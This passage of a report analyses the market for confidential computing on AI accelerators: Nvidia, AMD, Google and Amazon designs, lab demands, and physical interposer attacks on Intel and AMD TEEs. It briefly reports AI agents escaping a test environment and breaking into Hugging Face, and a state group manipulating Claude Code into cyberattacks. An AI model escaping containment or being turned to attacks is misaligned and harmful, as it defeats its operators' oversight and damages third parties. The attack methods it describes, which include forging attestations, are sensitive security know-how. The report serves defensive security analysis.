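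Customers of the neoclouds are concerned about more basic protections. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that he had found only one neocloud that separated its customers well enough to consider for Databricks' clients. He complained in the same remarks, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*, that some leading neoclouds lacked a "basic understanding" of customer isolation or of physical security in data centres.

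This is one buyer's view, but it is evidence that a large customer will reject suppliers over security. It also suggests that much of the current demand is for competent operation. Better chips could make up for some operator mistakes, but a neocloud that cannot isolate its customers from one another may also struggle to configure confidential computing.

### What the frontier labs have asked for

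Frontier labs have asked for secure accelerators more clearly than anyone else. In its May 2024 post *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI listed confidential computing on accelerators first among the measures it wanted. It called for trusted computing to extend "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves" (quoted by elsiejang1).

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the company's 2025 work with Pattern Labs as a way to improve the security of both its model weights and its users' data. The resulting paper offers design principles for engineers rather than demands to chip makers, but it does identify gaps. RAND's rule that the decryption key must never leave the trusted execution environment is hard to follow on some current systems, because the environment has no permanent storage for a key. A developer can get round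 this by keeping the environment running and holding the key in its encrypted memory, but this makes the system more complicated.

The paper also raises the possibility of keeping a dangerous model's weights inside a protected environment from the start of training, so that even its developer could never read them directly. That would require confidential computing that works for both the largest training runs and answering users' questions, and elsiejang1 describes Blackwell as only beginning to offer it.

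Vendors could draw a different conclusion from the labs' purchases than from their publications. In October 2025, about 17 months after its post, OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom for chips from 2026 onwards. Anthropic was already using Amazon's and Google's chips. When elsiejang1 compared public documentation for AI accelerators, only Nvidia's appeared to have their own trusted execution environment. AMD's could only be attached to one on the main processor, and Google's and Amazon's did not appear to encrypt their memory.

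The missing feature did not stop AMD, Google or Amazon from winning the labs' business, though labs also had other reasons to diversify, including price and the shortage of GPUs. The chips delivered under the new deals may be more secure than their predecessors, and a lab can keep its most sensitive weights on Nvidia machines. Still, sales alone would give a vendor little reason to add the feature quickly.

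### Selling models that run on the customer's machines

Labs have a stronger commercial motive to seek hardware security when they want to sell a model that runs outside their control. Some enterprises and governments insist on running AI on their own infrastructure, and Help Net Security reports that labs face growing requests to hand over their most valuable models for this purpose. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing its contract. Opaque's Imran Siddique said his company's standard is meant to protect "the model from the customer".

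Nvidia advertises its confidential computing as a way for "frontier model builders" to expand securely across global infrastructure. One of its products, Confidential Bare Metal, lets a lab rent whole servers in someone else's data center without a hypervisor. The lab has full control of the machines, and the data center's owner stays outside the protected area.

The neocloud Lambda says its largest customers already prefer bare-metal servers, and that the frontier labs among them want predictable performance and direct control of the firmware. Lambda benefits from saying this because it sells bare-metal servers, but its account is consistent with Nvidia's decision to build a product for the same customers.

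Google offers its Gemini models on customers' own premises using Nvidia's Blackwell chips with confidential computing, according to IT-Online, so it relies there on the protection in Nvidia's chips rather than on its own. Nvidia also lists as examples SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and works with the server maker Dell, and the speech company Deepgram.

These sales are the best evidence that the market can pay for protecting weights. If a bank will use Gemini only in its own data centre, Google can't make the sale unless it is willing to send the weights there. Protecting the weights therefore earns money directly, unlike protecting them against a theft that the developer's customers might never notice.

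But the customer in this arrangement has the machine on its premises and can open it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to deploying confidential AI, states that its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels. Opaque does not claim to have solved the problem either. Help Net Security notes that if an attacker extracts a signing key from the hardware, signatures made with it look as valid as before.

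Labs may reasonably accept this risk with an ordinary bank, which has a contract to honour and no laboratory for probing chips. The risk is harder to accept in a data centre run by a foreign government or by a company that must obey one. If labs begin to sell their best models there, they will have a commercial reason to ask Nvidia for tamper protection. They could instead send only older models, but then the customer would get a weaker product and Nvidia would get no new request.

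### What the labs have promised to resist

A lab that publicly committed to stopping top state attackers would have to buy hardware that could stop them. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which the company first applied to a model in May 2025, requires strong protection against most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out state programmes that use new techniques to target Anthropic specifically, which are the attackers that state-grade chips are meant to stop.

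Even within that scope, people disagree about what the standard requires of a cloud company. Some critics argue nobody in computer security would expect data in memory at an ordinary data centre to be safe from the senior executives who run it, since they can arrange physical access. Defenders of Anthropic's position believe the company meets the standard, including against partners' employees who can reach the machines but have no permission to see the weights. If the standard covers a hostile cloud executive, Anthropic needs chips that resist physical attack, or guards and procedures it can trust at every partner. Otherwise, today's products may be enough.

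Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was more ambitious. Its highest security level called for confidential TPUs and corresponded roughly to RAND's SL5. That level required that people generally be unable to access the weights, even by working together.

Labs often revise their frameworks and can weaken them, but a chip vendor has to settle a design years before the chip goes on sale. A framework therefore gives Nvidia or AMD much less assurance than a signed order for chips with a particular feature.

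### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed what people buy

In the best-known incident of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve stolen weights. Confidential computing protects a program from the machine's operator but does little to protect others from the program. Even a perfectly secure chip would not stop an agent from running away, and it would make the agent harder for its operator to watch.

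Nvidia responded with software for containing agents, which it says would have stopped the attack. According to The Pulse of NH's *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*, its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and SpaceX. The incidents gave Nvidia a reason to sell a different kind of security, which it can deliver without waiting for a new generation of chips.

Sellers also use attacks by states to argue for confidential hardware. VentureBeat's article on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into carrying out cyberattacks. Encrypting every link between GPUs would not have prevented this, because the attackers used the product through its normal interface and did not need the model's weights.

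The same article gives a reason why buyers might spend on other security measures first. In a 2025 IBM study of data breaches, 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper controls on who could use them. For a company without such controls, fixing passwords and permissions is cheaper than renting confidential GPUs and will probably prevent more breaches.

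## What chip designers have built and what they exclude

Only Nvidia's accelerators appear to have their own trusted execution environment (TEE), and the area it protects has grown over three chip generations from a single GPU to a rack of 72. Other chip designers have relied more on the server processor or the building that houses the machine for security.

### Hopper: one GPU

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU with confidential computing. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. The GPU works with an Intel or AMD server processor that has its own TEE. The customer's program runs on that processor in a protected virtual machine, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.

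elsiejang1 lists several gaps. The H100 blocks unauthorised reads of its memory but does not encrypt the contents. Some of the messages that the processor uses to direct the GPU travel unencrypted, and an observer could learn something from the timing of memory transfers. Hopper also doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training. It protects one GPU at a time, and the largest models need many.

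### Blackwell: a server of eight

Blackwell followed in 2024. On its HGX B200 and B300 servers, the GPUs encrypt the NVLink connections between them, so a model spread over as many as eight GPUs stays protected. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and states that software, firmware and the host never have access to it.

When a protected job starts on these servers, Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU's signed report together with measurements from the CPU's TEE, which uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The customer then sends the key that decrypts the model to a virtual machine inside that TEE. An attacker who breaks the Intel or AMD TEE can therefore get the key without breaking the GPU. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify this dependence as a gap, because Blackwell relies on a CPU TEE for memory isolation and code verification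 instead of controlling them on the accelerator. Under the draft, the accelerator would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and restore access only after encrypting its results.

The two designs also differ on how often to check the machine. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. The draft calls for continuous verification, with a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, because a check at start-up cannot detect later tampering.

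Nvidia added confidential computing to its largest Blackwell product, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, about two and a half years after announcing Blackwell. The NVL72 is a rack in which 72 GPUs and Nvidia's own Grace processors work as one machine, and many of the biggest AI installations use it. In January, Nvidia (2026) compared Grace with its successor, Vera, and listed confidential computing as supported only on Vera. Nvidia extended the feature to Grace Blackwell racks on 21 October 2026. The Chinese business news site Jiemian (界面新闻) reported the date in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

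If Grace has no TEE, something else must protect the racks. It may be Confidential Bare Metal, which Nvidia launched the same day. That product runs without a cloud operator's hypervisor, so the racks don't need protection from one.

Frontier labs used these racks despite the delay. According to Nvidia, OpenAI runs some of its most demanding work, including work for ChatGPT, on GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems at Google Cloud. Google did not support confidential computing on its GB300 machines until the October announcement. OpenAI put confidential accelerators first on its public list of security requests in May 2024, but it apparently did not make them a condition of renting these machines.

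### Vera Rubin: a rack of 72

Nvidia introduced Vera Rubin in January 2026 and calls it the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". One security domain covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links that connect them. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, or internal data connection. Nvidia says the system also protects the GPUs' memory and the registers that hold values during a calculation.

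It is less clear who controls the isolation. Nvidia describes a single domain that includes the processors. It does not claim that a Rubin GPU would protect its memory from an attacker who controlled the Vera processor beside it, which is the protection the SL5 draft calls for. By using its own processor, Nvidia removes Intel and AMD from the companies a customer must trust, but the customer then depends more on Nvidia's designs and signing keys. Buyers of the smaller HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 systems still depend on another company because those machines use x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make.

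The racks are shipping. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported mid-year that volume production was starting. Nvidia's Ian Buck later said that Amazon and Google Cloud were using the racks in production and that Nvidia was making more than 1,000 a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

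Cloud services that use the new protection are further behind. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, says it "intends to extend" Nvidia's third-generation confidential computing across the processors, GPUs and NVLink connections in its cloud. It expects the HGX Rubin NVL8 in the last quarter of 2026 and plans to start with selected bare-metal machines. These are plans, so a customer who rents a Rubin GPU today may not be able to turn on the protection.

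A protected rack is big enough to run a very large model but not to train one. Its 72 Rubin GPUs have 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 21 terabytes in total, while a model with three trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up three terabytes. Training the largest models takes many thousands of GPUs, and Nvidia already sells a prebuilt unit of seven racks, or 504 GPUs. The security domain Nvidia describes covers only one rack, so a developer that trains across racks needs separate encryption between them.

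Weights may also leave the protected domain by design. In March 2026 Nvidia added the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator specialised for fast responses, to the Rubin platform. Nvidia has also announced a partnership with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Nvidia's GPUs process a user's prompt and Cerebras hardware does other parts of the work. Any chip that computes a model's answers needs weights. Nvidia's description of the protected domain lists GPUs, processors and interconnects, but not Groq or Cerebras chips.

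### What Nvidia leaves out

Nvidia's deployment guide excludes physical attacks and side channels from its protection. RAND noted the gap in physical protection in 2024, citing Nvidia's H100 documentation. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues made the broader claim that "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks". Both sources they cite for it are Nvidia documents, a 2023 post about the H100 and an August 2025 white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, so the claim is well supported for Nvidia but less so for other vendors.

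Nvidia has not promised to stop a technician with a probe, though some protections it built for other reasons may get in his way. A customer who loses weights to such an attack therefore cannot say that the product failed to do what Nvidia claimed. Nvidia also tells customers that confidential computing does not by itself certify a workload and that their own security and compliance teams must check the whole system.

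### AMD: the processor's protection, extended to the GPU

AMD links its Instinct GPUs to a TEE on the server processor through SEV-TIO, which extends that processor's protection. A protected virtual machine on the processor can admit a GPU attached through PCIe, the standard connector for such devices. The TDISP protocol first authenticates the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel to it, after which the GPU is part of the virtual machine's trusted area.

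Pattern Labs and Anthropic called this weaker design "not airtight". It relies entirely on the processor's TEE and the PCIe link, and elsiejang1 notes that researchers have attacked SEV-SNP, the technology it depends on. Blackwell also depends on a processor's TEE, but its GPU has its own signing key and encrypts its traffic with other GPUs.

AMD announced Helios, its competitor to Nvidia's racks, in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia designs confidential computing into every component, while AMD emphasises open standards such as Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), which connects accelerators. A Helios rack has 31 terabytes of fast memory, 50% more than Nvidia's, so it can also hold any current model.

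Open standards could help security because outside researchers can read a published specification and look for mistakes, but an open standard does not by itself encrypt anything. The SL5 draft lists both UALink and NVLink among the connections that need hardware encryption, so AMD would have to meet the same requirement whichever link it used.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google's seventh-generation TPU has no trusted execution environment (TEE), but it has an integrated root of trust, secure boot (a check that the chip starts only approved firmware) and protection for its test and debugging functions, according to elsiejang1's reading of public documents in early 2026.

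Google rents out confidential Nvidia GPUs that work with AMD processors, and the machines encrypt data passing between the two, according to thenote.app's *Verifiable, private AI*. Google Cloud also publishes software that lets a customer's application open an encrypted session with a server only after the server has attested. The application sends its prompts through that session, and the server's TEE decrypts them and returns the answers through the same session.

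Google Cloud says its Confidential Space service removes the operator of the environment from the list of trusted parties and adds "hardened protection against cloud service provider access". Google is the cloud provider, so it is selling customers protection from its own staff. The post describes this as a defence against insider threats, a much weaker threat than a thousand state specialists.

Amazon's Nitro System, part of its server platform, isolates customers from Amazon's staff and from one another. It can also confirm that approved software is running before that software decrypts a model's weights. Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, have historically run only on the server's main processor. The weights must then move to the Trainium or Inferentia chip that does the calculation, where elsiejang1 found no on-chip memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's. Customers who rent Nvidia GPUs from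 Amazon can use Nitro and Nvidia's protection together.

Microsoft designs an accelerator called Maia, which elsiejang1's discussion of rival chips does not cover. Azure's confidential GPUs are no evidence about Maia's security, because Nvidia's hardware provides all of their protection.

### Apple's unusual threat model

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, running it on its own chips in its own data centres. It wanted the service to resist attackers, including those with physical access. Its stated goal was that even someone who tampered with servers in the supply chain, or got into a data centre, should not be able to single out one user's data without compromising the whole service. Apple said it would take detailed images of each server's components before sealing the machine and activating a tamper switch. It also promised to publish the servers' software for outside researchers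 to inspect.

These measures go further against physical attackers than anything in Nvidia's description of its GPUs. But they are part of Apple's servers and procedures, and they protect users' requests, which Apple has promised to keep private. In Google's data centres, where the service runs on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's exclusion of physical attacks still applies, so any physical protection must come from how Apple and Google handle the machines.

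### The products against the SL5 draft

The table compares five accelerators with the draft's chip requirements. "Not described" means the named source does not cover the point, though the feature may still exist.

| Requirement | Nvidia Blackwell, eight-GPU server | Nvidia Vera Rubin, 72-GPU rack | AMD Instinct | Google TPUv7 | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Shipping; Nvidia, 2026 | Racks shipping, some confidential cloud services only announced; MarketBeat and CoreWeave, 2026 | GPUs in use, Helios rack announced October 2025; VentureBeat, 2026 | In use; elsiejang1, early 2026 | In use; elsiejang1, early 2026 |
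| Root of trust and attestation | Yes, key fused into each GPU; Nvidia, 2026 | Yes; Nvidia, 2026 | Through the processor's TEE; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Root of trust, but no TEE to attest; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Through the Nitro platform; elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | No, depends on a CPU TEE; Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Not claimed; Nvidia, 2026 | No, depends on a CPU TEE; elsiejang1, early 2026 | No; elsiejang1, early 2026 | None found; elsiejang1, early 2026 |
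| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, up to eight GPUs; Nvidia, 2026 | Yes, all 72 GPUs; VentureBeat, 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | No, threat model excludes physical attacks; Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Not claimed; Nvidia, 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 |
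| Execution integrity | Partial, with no defence against composition attacks; Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Not described; Nvidia, 2026 | Not described; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Secure boot only; elsiejang1, early 2026 | Nitro checks software before it decrypts weights; elsiejang1, early 2026 |

Based on these sources, Blackwell and Vera Rubin each meet two of the five requirements, and no product meets the tamper protection requirement. The entries for AMD, Google and Amazon rely on one blogger's survey and could change if those companies publish more or release new chips.

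### Has the market been moving towards state-grade chips?

Between July 2023 and January 2026, Nvidia extended its protection from one GPU to eight and then to 72, though no law required it to. It also added a TEE to its own processor. These changes to silicon are expensive, and customers have been willing to pay for more than a token feature. If Nvidia continues at this pace, it might add accelerator-controlled isolation, or even tamper protection, without any government asking.

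A less encouraging explanation for the same history is that Nvidia widened the protection only to keep the product working. Its customers now run models that need many GPUs at once, and Nvidia has made the rack its basic unit of computing, so confidential computing that stopped at one GPU would have been useless to them. On this account, the protection expanded to cover larger machines, but the kind of attacker it was designed to stop did not change.

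Vendors mostly describe their security as protection from the cloud operator and from anyone who has hacked the operator. Nvidia's confidential virtual machines protect a customer's work "even from the host infrastructure provider". CoreWeave tells customers that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior", and lets them hold their own encryption keys and decide when CoreWeave's staff may have access.

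The encrypted links are an exception, at least in their effect. Encryption blocks attempts to copy data from the connections between GPUs, whether by an operator's software or by someone who attaches a probe to the wires. Thiergart and colleagues call for it because an attacker may intercept traffic on physical connections. Nvidia sells the feature as protection from the operator, but it also removes one of the easier physical attacks, without any customer having to ask for state-grade security.

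This kind of spillover has limits, because protecting a chip from the operator's software doesn't shield its power draw and electromagnetic emissions or make it erase its secrets when someone opens the package. Customers would have to want those features for their own sake. If a future Nvidia generation included one of them before any government required it, that would be much better evidence that commercial demand can produce this kind of security than another increase in the number of GPUs.

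### Do companies that run their own chips go further?

Google and Amazon make, run and use their own chips, but on the public evidence they protect them no better than Nvidia protects its GPUs.

One reason may be that attestation gives customers less assurance, and so earns less, when the operator also makes the chip. If a customer rents an Nvidia GPU from Google, Nvidia signs the statement that the machine is in a protected state. Google would need Nvidia's help, or a flaw in Nvidia's product, to fake it. If the customer rents a TPU, Google would be vouching for its own data centre. Attestation would still protect the customer from a rogue administrator or an intruder, but the customer would have to trust Google as a company to be honest.

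Apple has the same problem, and it responded by promising to let outsiders inspect its software. It built its stronger design because it had made users a promise about their data. A developer mainly worried about theft of its own weights makes the public no such promise, so it lacks that incentive.

Google and Amazon may protect their chips better than outsiders can tell. A company that sells chips has to describe their security features to win customers, while one that mostly uses its own has less reason to. Public information can also be misleading. elsiejang1 read two blog posts suggesting that Google's newest TPU supported confidential computing, and had to talk to a Google representative at a workshop to learn that it did not.

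Nvidia publishes much more, but publishing a design does not prove it works. elsiejang1 suggests asking every vendor how much it spends on outside security audits and on rewards for researchers who find flaws. The SL5 draft goes further and would have buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. They would check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A lab could run all of these tests on Nvidia servers it buys, but few of them on a TPU or Trainium chip it rents unless the cloud company cooperates.

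## Laboratory attacks and how vendors responded

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Since September 2025, researchers have broken the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of Intel and AMD servers four times with such attacks. Each time, they put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to watch or disturb the data passing between the memory and the main processor. They assumed an attacker who also controls the server's operating system, as a dishonest or hacked cloud operator would.

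### Four attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD servers encrypt protected memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In WireTap and TEE.fail, researchers used the interposer only to observe memory traffic, and worked out secret keys from the repeated patterns. The processors also lack a protection called freshness, so they cannot tell whether the data they read back is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. In Battering RAM and DDRop, the interposer interferes with the traffic, and the processor accepts the data it receives.

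The table combines the research teams' accounts, Intel's security notices and Goodin's (2025) reporting in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
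| Products attacked | SGX, with DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5; Nvidia's GPU attestation | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Interposer | Listens | Interferes; under €50 | Listens; under $1,000 | Interferes; $159 in parts |
| What broke | Keys that sign SGX attestations | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | On TDX, a victim's memory and the record of which software started; less on AMD |
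| What held | Servers with DDR5 | Servers with DDR5 | The GPU's own signing keys | Other customers' memory, if the operator has switched on TDX's stronger mode |

De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board takes minutes to install, after which the attack runs entirely in software, so the attacker needs to reach the machine only once. One version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to Goodin. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier research vastly overestimated the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

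At these prices, the parts fit the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale, but the expertise does not. The $159 for DDRop also excludes research and assembly. The DDRop team has published its designs, though, so the next attacker will need less skill. RAND requires a TEE to resist physical attack only from SL4 up, three levels above the level for the weakest attacker.

The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result for model weights. With one of Intel's signing keys, an attacker can forge the attestation that a key management system checks before releasing the key that decrypts a developer's weights. He can take the signing key from a server he owns, in his own building, so guards at the developer's cloud provider would not stop him. He would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key management system, which an intruder in the developer's cloud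 account might have.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protection without an attack on a GPU. Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 sign attestation reports that do not identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving. The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it were their own, alongside a forged Intel report. They did this with two applications, including a chat interface for a language model. The checks passed even though the GPU work ran outside any TEE, so passing them no longer proved to customers that the GPU was protecting their work. The four teams tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results do not show whether Nvidia's newer Vera processor would do better.

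### Why server chips lost a protection that PC chips had

Intel once sold processors that resisted this kind of attack. It introduced SGX in PC processors, and Goodin says one aim was to stop users from building devices that copied high-definition video. The chip therefore had to protect its memory from whoever had physical possession of the machine. It encrypted data differently on every write. It also kept a tree of counters and check values, with the top of the tree on the chip, so that it could detect altered or outdated data. This scheme covered at most 256 MB of memory.

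On servers, customers had begun to put whole applications inside SGX, which needs far more memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an account by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, explains why the tree made it hard to protect that much. Enlarging the part of the tree kept on the chip extends the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor then has to fetch more whenever it checks a piece of data, and the tree takes up memory that the server's owner has paid for. Intel eventually reached 1 terabyte on a server with two processors. Getting there from 256 MB with the old design would have taken about four more levels, since 1 terabyte is 4,096 (8 × 8 × 8 × 8) times as much.

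Johnson and colleagues called the choice a "performance vs security trade-off" and removed the tree. Encryption alone adds only a small delay to each memory access. In their comparison, the old and new designs both protect secrecy, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against an attacker with physical access, the new design protects neither integrity nor freshness, and it keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the encrypted text only once. Chuang and colleagues call the change "a step back".

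When Intel removed the tree, it replaced the tree's defences against software attacks. The server uses a spare bit in the memory's error-correction storage to mark protected data, and it checks at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same protected location. Intel therefore put engineering effort into keeping out a hacked operating system, as its cloud customers wanted, but gave up protection against an attacker with a probe.

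Buyers could have known about this, since Intel published the comparison in 2021 and the hyperscalers' engineers could understand it. SGX and its successor TDX still spread through the cloud, which suggests that large customers cared more about capacity and speed than about freshness. However, Intel did not offer them a server chip with both large memory and the old protection at a higher price, so they had no chance to show how much they would pay for that protection. Intel has since discontinued the PC version too, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attacks.

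### The vendors' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper. Intel said that such attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. A month later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announced no change in that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

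Intel's notice on Battering RAM also recommended an optional integrity mode, which can help against attacks that redirect memory traffic. But Intel offers that mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, not on the third-generation ones the researchers attacked, so owners of the vulnerable machines would have had to replace them to use it.

Intel's spokesman, Jerry Bryant, gave Goodin a more revealing answer. He said that fully addressing physical attacks on memory "results in significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership" and that Intel was still looking for a better balance. This is close to the earlier formula for when a feature pays for itself, since Intel can build the protection but expects it would make each server cost more to own than customers would accept. Bryant gave no figures, and Intel has reason to describe its product's limits as a sensible compromise.

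Nvidia told Goodin it was aware of the work and promised more details once the research was out. It said physical security and "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX" make such an attack on its GPUs less likely. TEE.fail had just defeated TDX's attestation, so the useful protection was physical security, which Nvidia's customers have to provide.

AMD treated attacks that need only software very differently. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. It works every time and needs no physical access. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE number and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In September,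 *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same internal network, Infinity Fabric. Even the protection that vendors sell and maintain against the operator's software has therefore had serious holes, and a state might not need to open the machine.

The difference in response fits the idea that vendors maintain what customers pay for, but it also depends partly on whether an update can fix the flaw. AMD could repair Fabricked with firmware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, and the Battering RAM team told SecurityWeek the same about its own attack. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD did issue a software fix for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same research group.

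### Whether a guarded building is enough

The vendors argue that data centres are responsible for physical security. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can reduce the risk from attacks on a switched-off machine, such as cold boot, and that modern data centres have several other layers of protection. This is a reasonable answer for a company renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Goodin, who is critical of the vendors, describes those providers' protection against physical and supply-chain attacks as extremely robust. Few hackers could reach the right server and attach a circuit board to it.

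HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, objected that the vendors had declared physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point". Customers buy a TEE because they don't want to trust the operator, who controls physical access to the server. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, said that a customer cannot verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

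The two sides have different attackers in mind. Guards protect well against outsiders and, with good procedures, against a single dishonest technician. Guards do nothing against an operator that decides to cheat, or against a customer that runs a developer's model on its own premises, as Google's Gemini customers can.

Guards also protect less well against a state than against a thief. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue insiders, tampering while a server is in transit, and legal compulsion by a government as ways to get physical access. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether governments could force a cloud company to attack its own TEE. If one could, guards would not help, because the company itself would be carrying out the attack.

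Some buyers may not have known that they had to rely on guards. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic, in a post about confidential chat, had said the TEE "includes protections against physical attacks". He counted more than a dozen other organisations that had made similarly confusing, misleading or false statements, though some of them describe the limits correctly elsewhere. A customer who believes the product already resists physical attack will not pay extra for a version that does. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, made worse by the vendors' own marketing.

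### What buyers and vendors have changed since

The best-documented reactions come from blockchain companies. They were unusually exposed because many of their networks let strangers join with any machine that had a valid attestation. Secret Network, which uses SGX to keep transactions private, stopped accepting new machines and now runs only on a list of known ones. Secret Labs, which works on the network, called physical access "essentially impossible in our cloud environments". Secret Labs is working with Intel and others on Proof of Cloud, a scheme for checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre. Meta told Goodin that extra protections in WhatsApp would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD chips Meta uses.

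These measures are cheap, and customers can adopt them without waiting for a new chip. A frontier lab could likewise release its weights only to particular processors in buildings it has inspected, which would block an attacker with a server in his basement. But a list of trusted machines gives no protection against an insider in the trusted building or a government with a court order. It also weakens the case for better chips, because customers who rely on a list have less reason to ask Intel or AMD for freshness.

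Of the protections on sale, the optional integrity mode comes closest to what the PC chips had. It attaches a short cryptographic check value to each block of memory and stores that value in space that normally holds error-correcting codes (Intel, 2026). This adds no memory traffic but makes the server less reliable at correcting errors. The mode detects some physical tampering, but not replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the data. Intel's April 2026 list of protections still gives "No" for replay by a physical attacker in both modes.

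DDRop tested that mode five months later. With TDX in its default setting, the researchers could read another customer's protected memory and then restore the original data without the victim noticing. The stronger mode would prevent this, but it does not stop an attacker from starting his own virtual machine with a backdoor and making it pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel had built the stronger mode before any of the four attacks appeared, so it is evidence that a vendor will sell some extra integrity protection without a legal requirement. Still, Intel left it off by default, and it also helps against software that corrupts memory, which gives Intel an ordinary commercial reason to offer it.

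Intel's next server processor, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Intel named security as one of its four main themes. ServeTheHome's report on the talk, *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), covers memory encryption and protection against software that corrupts neighbouring memory cells, but not freshness. The talk may have omitted it, and Intel would have settled most of the design before the attacks of autumn 2025. Whether a later generation adds freshness would be a fairer test of whether the publicity created demand. *TEE Anchor* judges it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes, and instead proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they control.

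## Measured costs in performance, chip area and schedule

Intel gave no figures for the overhead of full memory protection on its servers. For AI accelerators, however, several teams have measured how much Nvidia's confidential mode slows its GPUs, and others have simulated memory protection that goes further than any Nvidia describes.

### Nvidia's own benchmark

Nvidia advertises that inference (answering users' requests) runs in confidential mode at up to 98% of normal speed. Its test ran Qwen3.5-397B, a freely available model with 397 billion weights, on an HGX B300 server, with Intel's TDX protecting the processor side. The test covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens.

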